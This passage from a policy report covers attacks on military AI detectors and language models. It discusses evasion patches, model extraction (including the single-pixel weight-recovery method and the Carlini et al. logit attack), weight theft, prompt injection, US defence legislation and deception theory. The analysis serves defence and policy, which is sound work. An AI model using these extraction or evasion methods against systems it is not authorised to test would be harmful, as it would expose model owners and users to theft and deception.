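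Verification is also less conclusive. If the retrained detector finds launchers carrying the old panels, its owners know only that those panels no longer work. They still have to compute new panels against the new weights and test those. The tailored attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading a test with old attacks can be.

A fix to a line of code lasts unless a programmer reverses it, but a weakness that one update removes from a model can return with the next, because each round of training changes the weights. Programmers catch recurring bugs by keeping a test for each old one and running all the tests before every release. A model's owners could do the same with known attacks, which would add little extra work to existing practice and would catch old attacks that start working again.

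### One known pattern and the whole class

RAND's researchers were not very worried about known patterns because they expected retraining to deal with most of them quickly. If they are right, a detector's owner can treat each known pattern much like a software flaw.

The number of possible adversarial patterns is practically unlimited. After one pattern is removed, the attacker can use the same method to compute another against the new weights or a substitute model. Adversarial training makes many patterns less effective at once, and certified methods rule out small changes, but neither eliminates all adversarial patterns. The detector would never be safe, however quickly its owners retrained it, if the attacker always had a new pattern ready when the old one failed.

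A real enemy would have trouble keeping up that pace. It would need to print new panels and deliver them to every launcher. It would also need to know that the old ones had stopped working, which it might learn only by losing launchers. Patching one pattern at a time can therefore be worthwhile in war, even though it never ends, because it makes more work for the attacker and leaves them unsure whether the disguise is still effective.

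Musser and colleagues expected owners of models to rely more on mitigation, which limits the harm from a weakness, and less on remediation, which removes it. They also expected more organisations to keep using systems with known vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity has procedures for this because power stations and hospitals often run equipment that nobody can update. The owner records the risk, adds other safeguards, and names an official who accepts the remaining risk.

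Aviation may offer a better way to manage the remaining risk. Engineers cannot stop metal from fatiguing, so they measure how fast cracks grow, set inspection intervals and retire parts after a fixed number of flights. Testers could similarly measure a detector's miss rate under attack and set a deadline for measuring it again. This would replace the assumption that a weakness is either present or repaired. It would require regular attacks by skilled testers, whom most software offices do not employ.

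### Stolen weights, copied models and corrupted code

Existing practice fits much better where the attacker has to gain access to a computer. A model's weights are a file, and an organisation can protect them as it protects other secret files, with encryption, restricted accounts and logs of who opened them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nearly all of the methods, such as stealing passwords, bribing staff and tampering with hardware, would be familiar to a network defender.

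Limiting outgoing traffic protects large models better than small ones. If a data centre limits traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 million bits a second, a two-terabyte language model would take more than 18 days to copy, which gives the defenders a good chance of noticing. YOLOv3, the detector that Woo and Lee attacked, has about 62 million weights and would take just over three minutes. A force also has to put its detectors on drones, some of which will crash in enemy territory. Armies have long fitted sensitive equipment with chips that erase their contents when someone opens the case, and the same chips can hold weights.

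The main benefit of preventing model theft is probably that the enemy does not get a detector without having to build one. Preventing theft does less to stop evasion, since RAND's black-box attack was nearly as effective as its white-box one.

Model extraction copies a model from its answers, so protecting the model file does not prevent it. The simple linear detector is easy to copy. An attacker submits a black picture with a single white pixel, and the returned score is that pixel's weight. Repeating this for each of the 10,000 pixels gives them the whole model. Real networks are not linear, so an attacker usually trains a copy on many questions and answers, and the result is only an approximation.

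An attacker can still copy parts of a large commercial model exactly, up to a change of coordinates. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. These lists of scores can therefore differ in only h independent ways, whatever the questions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can work out h and then the matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20. The affected companies then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, which was an ordinary repair because the weakness lay in what the interfaces revealed.

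The linear detector's owner could also round its scores or report only "launcher" or "no launcher", which would force the attacker to send many more queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch even the easy version of the attack to 100 days, and 10,000 nearly black pictures would stand out in the logs. These measures stop working once the enemy captures a drone, since nobody can limit or log the queries it runs on the captured model.

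The usual cybersecurity routine fully covers corrupted libraries. In December 2024, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into several releases of Ultralytics, a library that many developers use to build YOLO object detectors. The maintainers withdrew those releases and published clean ones, and users only had to check their version number. Model files can also carry malicious code. One common Python format lets a file contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it. Developers can avoid this by switching to a format that stores only numbers, but the switch does not help them detect a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

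### Separate rules or extended ones

Comiter argued in 2019 that AI needs a separate compliance regime because programmers can correct bugs, whereas attacks on AI exploit limits of the learning method that nobody knew how to remove. He therefore wanted organisations to test a model's suitability before adopting it, by weighing how much it helps, how easily an enemy could attack it and how much damage would follow. They might then decide to keep a person or older software in the role. He also wanted them to map which systems share data or models, so that the owners of the rest could be warned if one was attacked.

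Musser and colleagues reported on a July 2022 workshop of security staff, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that models differ from ordinary software, but did not think the differences large enough to justify separate processes. They judged CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities and urged organisations to experiment with them. They also warned against simply handing the work to existing security teams, which often lack the skills to recognise an attack on a model.

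The two positions differ less than their labels suggest. A standard risk assessment already allows an organisation to reject a product that is too dangerous, and Comiter's suitability test applies the same principle to models. His map of shared data and models resembles the inventories that companies keep of shared software. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to use legal authority. Comiter wanted regulators to make compliance compulsory for government and high-risk uses, while the workshop avoided sweeping legal changes because too little was known about attacks on deployed systems.

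More recent critics doubt that any process is enough. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and Raghavan describe AI agents using the fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that an attacker can corrupt every stage of the cycle, and that developers must design integrity into these systems from the start because they cannot add it later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that prompt injection can be cured, but takes the more conventional approach of trying to limit the damage.

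The critics are right that a repair is missing, but their argument applies most strongly to evasion and prompt injection. An organisation can accept it without setting up a second office to guard passwords, libraries and weight files. Testing models and recording weakness as a rate are new to most security teams, but the existing office could do both.

### What standards bodies and ministries chose

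Official bodies have mostly extended their existing cybersecurity practice. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Three of these goals, disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy, closely match the traditional concerns of information security. The fourth, misuse, applies to generative models and includes getting a model to produce material that its makers tried to block.

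MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, copies the layout of the organisation's older catalogue of hacking techniques. Its columns follow an intrusion from reconnaissance to final damage. MITRE kept most of the older catalogue's columns and added ones for gaining access to a model and for preparing an attack on it. An analyst who already tracks hackers can therefore read ATLAS with little training. The layout suits an attacker who moves through a network in steps better than one who hangs a panel on a lorry to mislead a model.

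In May 2025, US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on the data that models learn from and use. Much of it covers familiar measures such as encryption, digital signatures, access controls and records of where data came from. The agencies apply these measures to poisoned data and to drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate without any attack. A signature, like a hash, cannot reveal a label that was false from the start.

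Britain has both written separate guidance for AI and extended existing rules to cover it. In January 2025, the government issued a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, on the grounds that models face distinct risks such as data poisoning. Much of the code covers practices that apply to any software, such as keeping inventories, securing supply chains, monitoring and updating. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds duties for AI to the ministry's existing safety and security rules and makes designated senior officers responsible for them.

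NIST is also drafting overlays for AI, which are sets of additions and adjustments to its main catalogue of security controls. These matter for the Pentagon because Congress has told it to build on the series of documents that includes the catalogue.

### Section 1513

Congress wrote this preference for extension into law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires. According to the copy in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reports. It applies to a model's weights, training data and testing software as well as its code. The Secretary must implement it, to the greatest extent feasible, as "an extension or augmentation of existing cybersecurity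 frameworks".

The statute names one of those frameworks, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. Its requirements mainly concern confidentiality on company networks. They are a sensible base for protecting model weights from theft, but covering poisoned data and tampering would take almost entirely new requirements.

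Section 1513 also gives priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest hackers most. Contractors working on these systems would face the strictest rules, with protection similar to that of national security systems. A small detector on a cheap drone would probably rank low, although panels are most likely to fool this kind of model. Where feasible, any extra requirements should apply to all Pentagon software, with special components for AI.

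A companion provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy within 180 days and lists prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious model files among the threats. Neither section names evasion attacks. The Pentagon could include them under "adversarial tampering" or "unauthorized manipulation", but a lawyer could object that the launcher crew never tampers with the system. The same act also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

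### How far the Pentagon had got by December 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. Ferraro (2026) notes in *CMMC For AI?* that the section requires only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. He adds that CMMC began with the act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, binding rules on AI security would reach contractors in about 2031.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or the update by early December 2026. There is also no public sign of the Section 1512 policy, which was due on the same day as the update, or of the review of current practice that Congress wanted by 31 August. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the update and the review go to congressional committees and may be classified.

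Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the department will give security much weight. Under the law, it must balance the risks of insecure AI against the drawbacks of slowing development. They contrast this requirement with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026, in which he declared that "speed wins" and treated delay as the greater danger. They urge Congress to check that the department takes threats such as tampering seriously.

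The department already handles AI through its ordinary procedures. In February 2026, a Marine Corps team said it certifies AI as it would any other information technology, but worried that someone might manipulate it after deployment. The worry is reasonable because a certificate covers a system as it stood when examiners approved it, and an enemy can defeat an unchanged system by changing its inputs.

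The Pentagon has already extended some cybersecurity practices to AI without waiting for Section 1513. An instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, much as they list a program's components. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services that meet requirements in the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which adapts an existing process to AI. The instruction covers AI as a programming tool, so it does not apply to a detector on a drone. But the same kind of record would help the owner of a poisoned dataset find every model trained on it.

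A presidential memorandum of June 2026 may complicate repairs. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system used for national security, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Such clauses would prevent a supplier from weakening a model during a war, but they could also prevent it from issuing an urgent fix on its own authority. The Pentagon would then need staff who can test and approve each update quickly.

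### The bills for the following year

Proposals for fiscal 2027 would fill one of the largest gaps, the lack of a place to report weaknesses. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would create a Pentagon-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reported that the full committee's bill included the programme. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without fear of punishment, and a designated official would decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response.

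The text defines a vulnerability broadly enough to avoid some of the problems with CVE. The definition covers any exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could affect a mission or cause unintended behaviour, so nobody would have to identify a faulty line of code. Incidents include near misses that could foreseeably have caused serious harm, which would probably cover the false report about the Chinese ship. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that it had carried out any planned mitigation before continuing to use the system. It would not have to prove that the weakness was gone, which is sensible when nobody can fully remove it.

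The same text would also have the department aim to deploy new AI systems on its general platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include adversarial testing and supply-chain checks.

The Senate committee's bill would name a senior official for "adversarial AI" by March 2027 and set up a governance structure by January 2028, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. "Adversarial AI" can mean attacks on models or an enemy's use of AI, which would need quite different staff. A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, introduced on 29 September, focuses on theft and sabotage. It would require the largest AI suppliers to report how they protect their models and weights, and to notify the Pentagon of any acute national security risk within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

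None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that a vote to take up the Senate's defence bill failed on 14 July (*FY2027 NDAA*, 2026) and that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate a joint text, with control of both chambers about to change hands. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to be settled together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

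If the 30-day target stays in place, testers will have time to scan a new model's files for malicious code and rerun a library of known attacks. They will probably need longer to devise new attacks for the department's own tasks, and the supplier may release another version before they finish.

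## Deception, electronic warfare and intelligence analysis when the target is a machine

Software testers look for inputs that make a model fail, whereas deception planners decide what they want the enemy to do and then work out what the enemy has to see. The literature on deception planning is much older than machine learning, and a good deal of it applies to the launcher's panels.

### Deception theory and the Normandy landings

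*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) compares the deception doctrines of several armed forces. Under NATO's doctrine, planners should conceal the real and reveal the false, reinforce what the target already believes, and produce a particular behaviour. US doctrine also requires a plan to lead to a specific decision, because a false belief is useless if the enemy acts on it in the wrong way. The British officer Dudley Clarke learned this in early 1941, when he convinced the Italians that an attack was coming in British Somaliland. They withdrew from the territory and strengthened their forces in Eritrea, where the real attack was due.

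The Allied plan to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings of June 1944, called Fortitude South, had all of these elements. The Allies hid the real assault force by camouflaging its camps and restricting its radio traffic. They showed a false one by inventing an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft, a fake radio network and reports from double agents. They exploited the German expectation that an invader would choose the shortest crossing, to the Pas-de-Calais. They wanted the German Fifteenth Army to stay near Calais, and most of it did for weeks after the landings.

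An evasion attack hides a real object only from the model, whereas camouflage netting also hides a vehicle from people who look at the picture.

An attacker can show the false by forging a report or building a dummy launcher. Against a model, they could also lay out a tarpaulin with a pattern calculated to make the detector label it "launcher", even though it looks like nothing in particular to a person. This would cost less than a dummy landing craft, which had to look real to a German pilot. However, an analyst who checks the detection will reject it at once. Zhang and colleagues add that every false detection an analyst identifies gives the defender a new example for retraining.

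Ryan and Singer also reproduce ten maxims of deception from a 1981 project at the US Central Intelligence Agency. The first, Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. A model's nearest equivalent to a belief is a pattern in its training data. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a model might learn to recognise destroyers by their grey hulls and container ships by their black, blue or green ones. A navy could then disguise a destroyer by repainting it. Data poisoning goes further because it lets the attacker create the pattern that a later disguise will exploit, whereas the planners of 1944 had to work mostly with what the Germans already believed.

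The action a deceiver wants usually still depends on a person. US doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a channel to the commander, not as the target. This fits the launcher case, where the detector's error helps the deceiver because an analyst does not open the frame. It fits an autonomous weapon less well, since the model's output may trigger the weapon directly. The US Marine Corps has already widened its definition of deception to include deceiving the machines that people rely on.

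It is harder to tell whether a deception is working when the target is a machine. Another CIA maxim is to check, which the Allies could do in 1944 because they could read enough German radio traffic. An enemy trying to fool a classified detector may have to judge success by whether its own launchers survive, and they could survive for other reasons.

Deception theorists distinguish increasing the target's uncertainty from making the target confident of something false. A German general who was unsure where the invasion would come could hold troops in reserve or order more reconnaissance. A detector that reports only what scores above a fixed threshold does neither. If the threshold is 50% and a pattern lowers a launcher's score from 90% to 40%, the detector reports nothing, as it would for an empty field, so increasing uncertainty is enough to hide the launcher. The detector's owners could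 fix part of this without any new theory by sending doubtful detections to an analyst, if they have enough analysts.

Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college, argues that machines upset military thinking more deeply. Soldiers fire at enemy positions partly to frighten the people in them into taking cover, but an autonomous weapon cannot be frightened. Strom proposes a new framework for analysing how to deceive machine-learning algorithms and tests it on simple classifiers with simulated data. The framework compares the strength of evasion and poisoning attacks, which commanders need to know, but it does not replace the older advice about what to hide, what to show and what to make the enemy do as a result.

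### Electronic warfare as a precedent

The closest precedent for fielding models that an adversary can defeat is probably the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. Zhang and colleagues point out that the US military has experience of adopting technologies it knows an adversary could defeat. Drawing on Alfred Price's history *Instruments of Darkness*, they argue that it mattered how quickly each side recognised that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

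The British use of "Window", strips of metal foil that confused radar, illustrates all three. German Würzburg radars used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, and foil strips about half that length reflect such waves strongly. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers dropped clouds of the strips on the way to Hamburg and filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual. The Germans knew immediately that something was wrong. They sent up single-seat fighters to find the bombers by eye, and by early 1944 many of their night fighters carried a radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing strips did little to disrupt.

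A force can replace a detector's weights far faster than it can build and fit a new radar. Research on attacking models is also more open. Zhang and colleagues note that academics publish most new attacks on models, unlike most cyberattacks, so a defence ministry can reproduce them before an enemy tries them.

However, the German operators could see the false echoes on their screens, whereas a detector fooled into missing a target gives the same blank result as it would for an empty landscape.

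Electronic warfare had silent failures too. British bombers carried a radar called Monica that warned the crew of aircraft behind them. In 1944 German night fighters began using a receiver, Flensburg, to home in on Monica's signals. Monica kept working as designed, so the crews had no obvious reason to switch it off. The British discovered the problem in July, when they examined the equipment of a German night fighter that had landed in England by mistake, and they quickly withdrew Monica. The case suggests that electronic warfare is still a relevant precedent for failures that give no sign, but a less reassuring one, because the British discovered this failure by luck.

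A force can rely less on luck by checking pictures in which its detector found nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 such pictures a day, each of a different scene, and five contain launchers with panels. An analyst who opens 200 at random each day has about a 10% chance of finding at least one launcher on a given day, and about a 64% chance over ten days. If tracks or radio intercepts narrowed the search to 1,000 pictures that included all five, opening 200 of them would give a 67% chance on the first day.

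The enemy may also delay using its best disguise. The British had Window ready in 1942 but held it back for more than a year, largely because they feared the Germans would copy it. One of the CIA's maxims, which draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, is that deceivers should save some assets for when they matter most. A detector that has passed months of spot checks could therefore still fail on the first day of a war.

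The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends starting deception earlier, because China is already training recognition models on pictures of American ships. It proposes new paint schemes and removable structures that change a ship's outline, particularly in foreign ports. This would probably work best for features the navy wants the enemy's models to learn wrongly. Showing the exact disguise it meant to use in war would give the enemy pictures to train on.

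### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have methods for noticing deception when nothing looks wrong. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He designed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting evidence for it.

In Heuer's eight-step procedure, analysts first list all the reasonable hypotheses. They then list the evidence and arguments for and against each, including the absence of things they would expect to see. Third, they draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They work through the matrix one row at a time, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

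Fourth, they refine the hypotheses and discard rows that fit them all equally well. Fifth, they compare the columns and try to disprove hypotheses, paying more attention to evidence against each one than to evidence for it. Sixth, they ask how the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong or faked. Finally, they report how likely each hypothesis is, not just the favourite, and list future observations that would change their minds.

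Suppose a drone has photographed a site where other reports have placed a launcher, and the detector finds nothing. There may be no launcher, or it may be hidden from the camera, for instance by netting. It may also be visible in the picture but fitted with panels that fooled the model.

| Evidence | No launcher | Launcher hidden from the sensor | Launcher visible but the model fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
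| The detector finds nothing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fresh tracks of a heavy vehicle end at the site | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Radar that can see through netting shows a large metal object | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| An analyst opens the picture and sees only netting | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| An analyst opens the picture and sees a launcher | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| A detector trained on different data finds a launcher in the same picture | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

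The first row doesn't help to choose between these hypotheses, although a busy staff might treat it as proof that the site is empty. The tracks and the radar count against an empty site, but they don't distinguish a hidden launcher from a fooled model. Only a second examination of the same picture does that, because the launcher is visible there if the model was fooled but not if it is under netting. The staff need another kind of sensor to find a launcher under netting, but to find one that fooled the model they need a person or a different model to look at the picture they already have.

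Rough probabilities show how much each row helps. Suppose that after the detector finds nothing, the analysts put the chance of no launcher at 90%, of a hidden one at 7% and of a fooled model at 3%. They judge that such tracks would appear 60% of the time if a launcher were there and 5% of the time if not. Seeing the tracks changes the three chances to about 43%, 40% and 17%. They then run a second detector on the picture. It would find a visible launcher with panels half the time, and raise a false alarm 2% of the time otherwise. If it reports a launcher, the chance that the first model was fooled rises to about 84%. If it finds nothing, that chance falls from 17% to just under 10%.

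MITRE's *Midway Revisited* describes partly automated tools for this kind of reasoning. Analysts or software propose hypotheses, a Bayesian network connects them to possible observations, and a sensitivity analysis ranks the observations by usefulness. Analysts can use the ranking to see which evidence a deceiver has to hide and they have to uncover. MITRE illustrated the process with the 1942 Battle of Midway, arguing that the Japanese navy could have used it to detect the deception that helped American carriers ambush the Japanese carriers. MITRE built this reconstruction knowing how the battle ended, so the example is weak evidence that the method would have worked at the time.

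Evidence that the basic method improves analysts' judgment is also limited. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task with a known correct answer. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and there were some signs that it increased inconsistency and error. In the launcher case, the method may help mainly by making someone write "the model was fooled" at the top of a column and consider it.

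### Where counter-deception breaks down

Analysts usually detect deception by noticing something odd, such as a tank that leaves no tracks or a radio network that is too regular. A small, calculated change to an image gives them no such clue. This is less serious for the launcher, because a person who opens the picture will disagree with the model, and that disagreement is a warning. The danger is greater where people cannot easily check the data themselves, as with raw radar returns.

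Questions about a source's motives are also much less useful when the source is a machine. *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, offers checklists for deception that cover an adversary's motive, opportunity and means, its past practices, and how easily it could manipulate the source. An officer can ask whether a human agent needs money or how he learned what he claims to know. A detector has no motives to examine and cannot explain where its answer came from. But the enemy still has motives, and analysts can still ask who supplied the training data and who controls the scene in front of the camera.

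Past performance is also a poor guide. Intelligence services grade human sources partly on how often they have been right. A detector that found 95% of launchers in peacetime would get a high grade, but that would reveal little about its performance against panels. Human sources pose the same problem. Juan Pujol, the double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent the Germans true information for years to earn their trust, including a warning about the Normandy landings that his controllers timed to arrive too late to be useful. Days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans believed him. They had no comparable way to test Pujol, but a detector's owners can attack it themselves and measure its miss rate.

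The most damaging failure concerns corroboration. Analysts give a claim more weight when several independent sources agree, but detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a pattern on a launcher has a 0.6 chance of fooling each of three detectors. If their errors are independent, all three miss the launcher 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. If each later detector instead has a 0.8 chance of failing once the previous one has failed, all three miss it 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4% of the time, which is slightly worse than two independent detectors (36%). Three exact copies that process the same picture always agree, so they miss it 60% of the time.

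An analyst who ignores this will be too confident that no launcher is there. Suppose the analyst gives even odds that a launcher with panels is standing in the open, and all three detectors find nothing. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance of a launcher falls to about 18% if the detectors' errors are independent, to 28% if they are linked as above, and only to 38% if the detectors are copies.

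Human observers also make shared mistakes, especially if they had the same training or have read each other's reports. But no two analysts are identical, and a service can usually work out who has talked to whom. Models from different suppliers may share a pretrained network or a public dataset without the user knowing. A staff can measure how far the models' errors overlap by running the same attacks on all of them and counting how often they fail together. Heuer's matrix would then need little change, because analysts would enter related detectors as one row and write the measured joint failure rate next to it.

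The Chinese military is already practising for these problems. Under the heading of "counter-AI warfare", it teaches troops to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's systems, according to Singer and Graham (2025) in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. Defense One (2025) reports that it also trains for defence. In an August 2023 exercise, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so that its pilots had to tell them apart. The Chinese military's newspaper has urged commanders to practise deciding when to overrule an AI, using simulations that include deception. That would address the habit of accepting a machine's answer unchecked, though neither article reports whether the training works.

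### Whether machines favour the hider

Many strategists have assumed that better sensors and faster analysis will make it nearly impossible to hide on a battlefield. An article in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the defence company Anduril, who predicted that a world full of sensors would make hiding far harder. The same article describes generative AI as a powerful way to fake signals such as text and voice messages.

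Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may help those who hide at least as much as those who search. A deceiver knows the truth about their own forces and can gather unlimited data on them, while the opponent has only noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal point to generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. A force could use the technique to create convincing radar or heat signatures for equipment that does not exist. Tools for detecting fakes usually need genuine examples for comparison, of which a careful enemy would provide few.

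In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist developed the idea of a "fog of war machine", an automated planner of military deceptions. Karadeniz (2025) explains in a review that the term covers a combination of methods, such as deepfakes, false signals and radar deception, rather than a single device. RAND's 2026 report on future warfare, which Geist co-wrote, extends the idea to the movement of whole forces. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* summarises the report's examples: software could direct swarms of decoys, move troops while no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic, and deliberately reveal some real units to add to the confusion.

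Part of RAND's case is mathematical. A searcher with several sensors must work out which detections belong to the same object. If three sensors each detect five vehicles, there are 120 ways to match the second sensor's list to the first and 120 ways to match the third, or 14,400 combinations. Five decoys raise the number to about 13 trillion. With three or more sensors, the matching problem is NP-hard, and no known method for solving such problems is always both fast and exact.

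That result does not by itself favour the hider, because it describes the worst case. Tracking software can rule out most combinations, since two detections ten kilometres apart are seldom the same vehicle. The decoys would have to be close to the real vehicles, or move like them, to keep the problem hard. Geist and Blumenthal warn more generally, and more convincingly, that every method of combining data depends on assumptions, and that an enemy who learns them can look for situations in which they are false.

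RAND's forecast is moderate. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Burdette and colleagues think countermeasures can keep the contest between hiding and finding open. The Australian Department of Defence's earlier paper, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), takes a similar view. It argues that AI's main use in war for the short to medium term is to "find and fool", because AI is very good at picking objects out of clutter and is also easily misled.

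Deception doesn't require adversarial patterns. As in RAND's tests on recorded speech, a cruder and cheaper method may work better. A good physical decoy fools people as well as machines, so it can pass a human check, and its makers don't need to know anything about the enemy's model. It is also harder to defeat by retraining, because a detector can learn to ignore a printed pattern but can distinguish a dummy launcher from a real one only if the sensor captures some difference between them.

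CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* describes how Task Force Troy, a small unit, used decoys and broadcasts in the 1991 Gulf War to hold Iraqi attention along a front that would normally need a division. The study finds that deception works best when it combines physical displays, radio and sound signatures, and believable behaviour. A patch that fools a camera contributes to only one of these, but that may be enough against a drone whose only sensor is a camera, and a patch is much easier to carry than an inflatable launcher.

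### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers more evidence about deceiving people than about deceiving models. Ryan and Singer cite Ukraine's preparations for its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region as a case of Magruder's principle, since Ukraine encouraged the existing belief that it could not mount a large attack. Before an assault on a trench near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded voices meant to deceive Russian soldiers. Uncrewed ground vehicles and drones then took the trench without any soldier crossing the front line.

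The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Outsiders could not easily confirm the count. The officials said Russian drone operators had spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, so by this account the decoys fooled human observers.

Russia uses decoys to overload Ukraine's air defences. Ryan and Singer write that it sends dozens almost every night to confuse commanders about which drones are real targets. Better recognition software would give the defenders only limited help. Suppose a raid consists of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and a model sorts each correctly 90% of the time. If the defenders engage only the drones that the model labels as armed, they engage 58 drones instead of 100 but let six armed ones through. They may prefer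 to keep shooting at everything, and would then still fire at all 40 decoys, even though the model is fairly accurate.

The clearest example of a disguise against machines, and one of the crudest, is Russia's use of car tyres to cover the wings of some bombers, which satellite images showed in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft, The War Zone reported. Choosing tyres required no gradient calculations. Such models were probably trained on few pictures of aircraft with tyres on top, and the tyres break up the outline that a missile compares with its stored image.

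It is not publicly known whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers at several Russian airfields, and Ukrainian footage showed drones reaching aircraft with tyres on their wings. But people steered the drones by video, reportedly with automatic guidance in case the link failed, so the raid did not test whether tyres can fool a missile that has to recognise its target without human help.

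## Counterintelligence and insider-risk methods applied to models

Several writers now want to manage language models much as intelligence services have long managed the people they trust with secrets, because these models increasingly select what an analyst reads. A deceiver outside an organisation has to guess what its staff will see, but a spy on the staff can find out, and a senior spy can influence it.

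### How services manage trusted people

Before an intelligence service hires someone, investigators vet them by checking their identity, criminal record, work history, debts and foreign contacts. The need-to-know rule limits each officer to the files the job requires. Supervisors and software monitor what officers do with their access, and investigators repeat the vetting every few years because people change. If an officer turns out to be a spy, the service carries out a damage assessment to establish what the spy betrayed and which of its judgments it can no longer trust.

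The United States has largely replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism, financial and public records at any time, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, and an alert can lead officials to suspend or revoke a clearance. Periodic reinvestigations ended in June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Cleared contractors must still complete a new questionnaire every five years, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency announced in May 2026.

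The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting are late. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) also finds that continuous vetting alerts turn up information nobody had reported. However, the number of alerts awaiting a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

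### How well these methods catch spies

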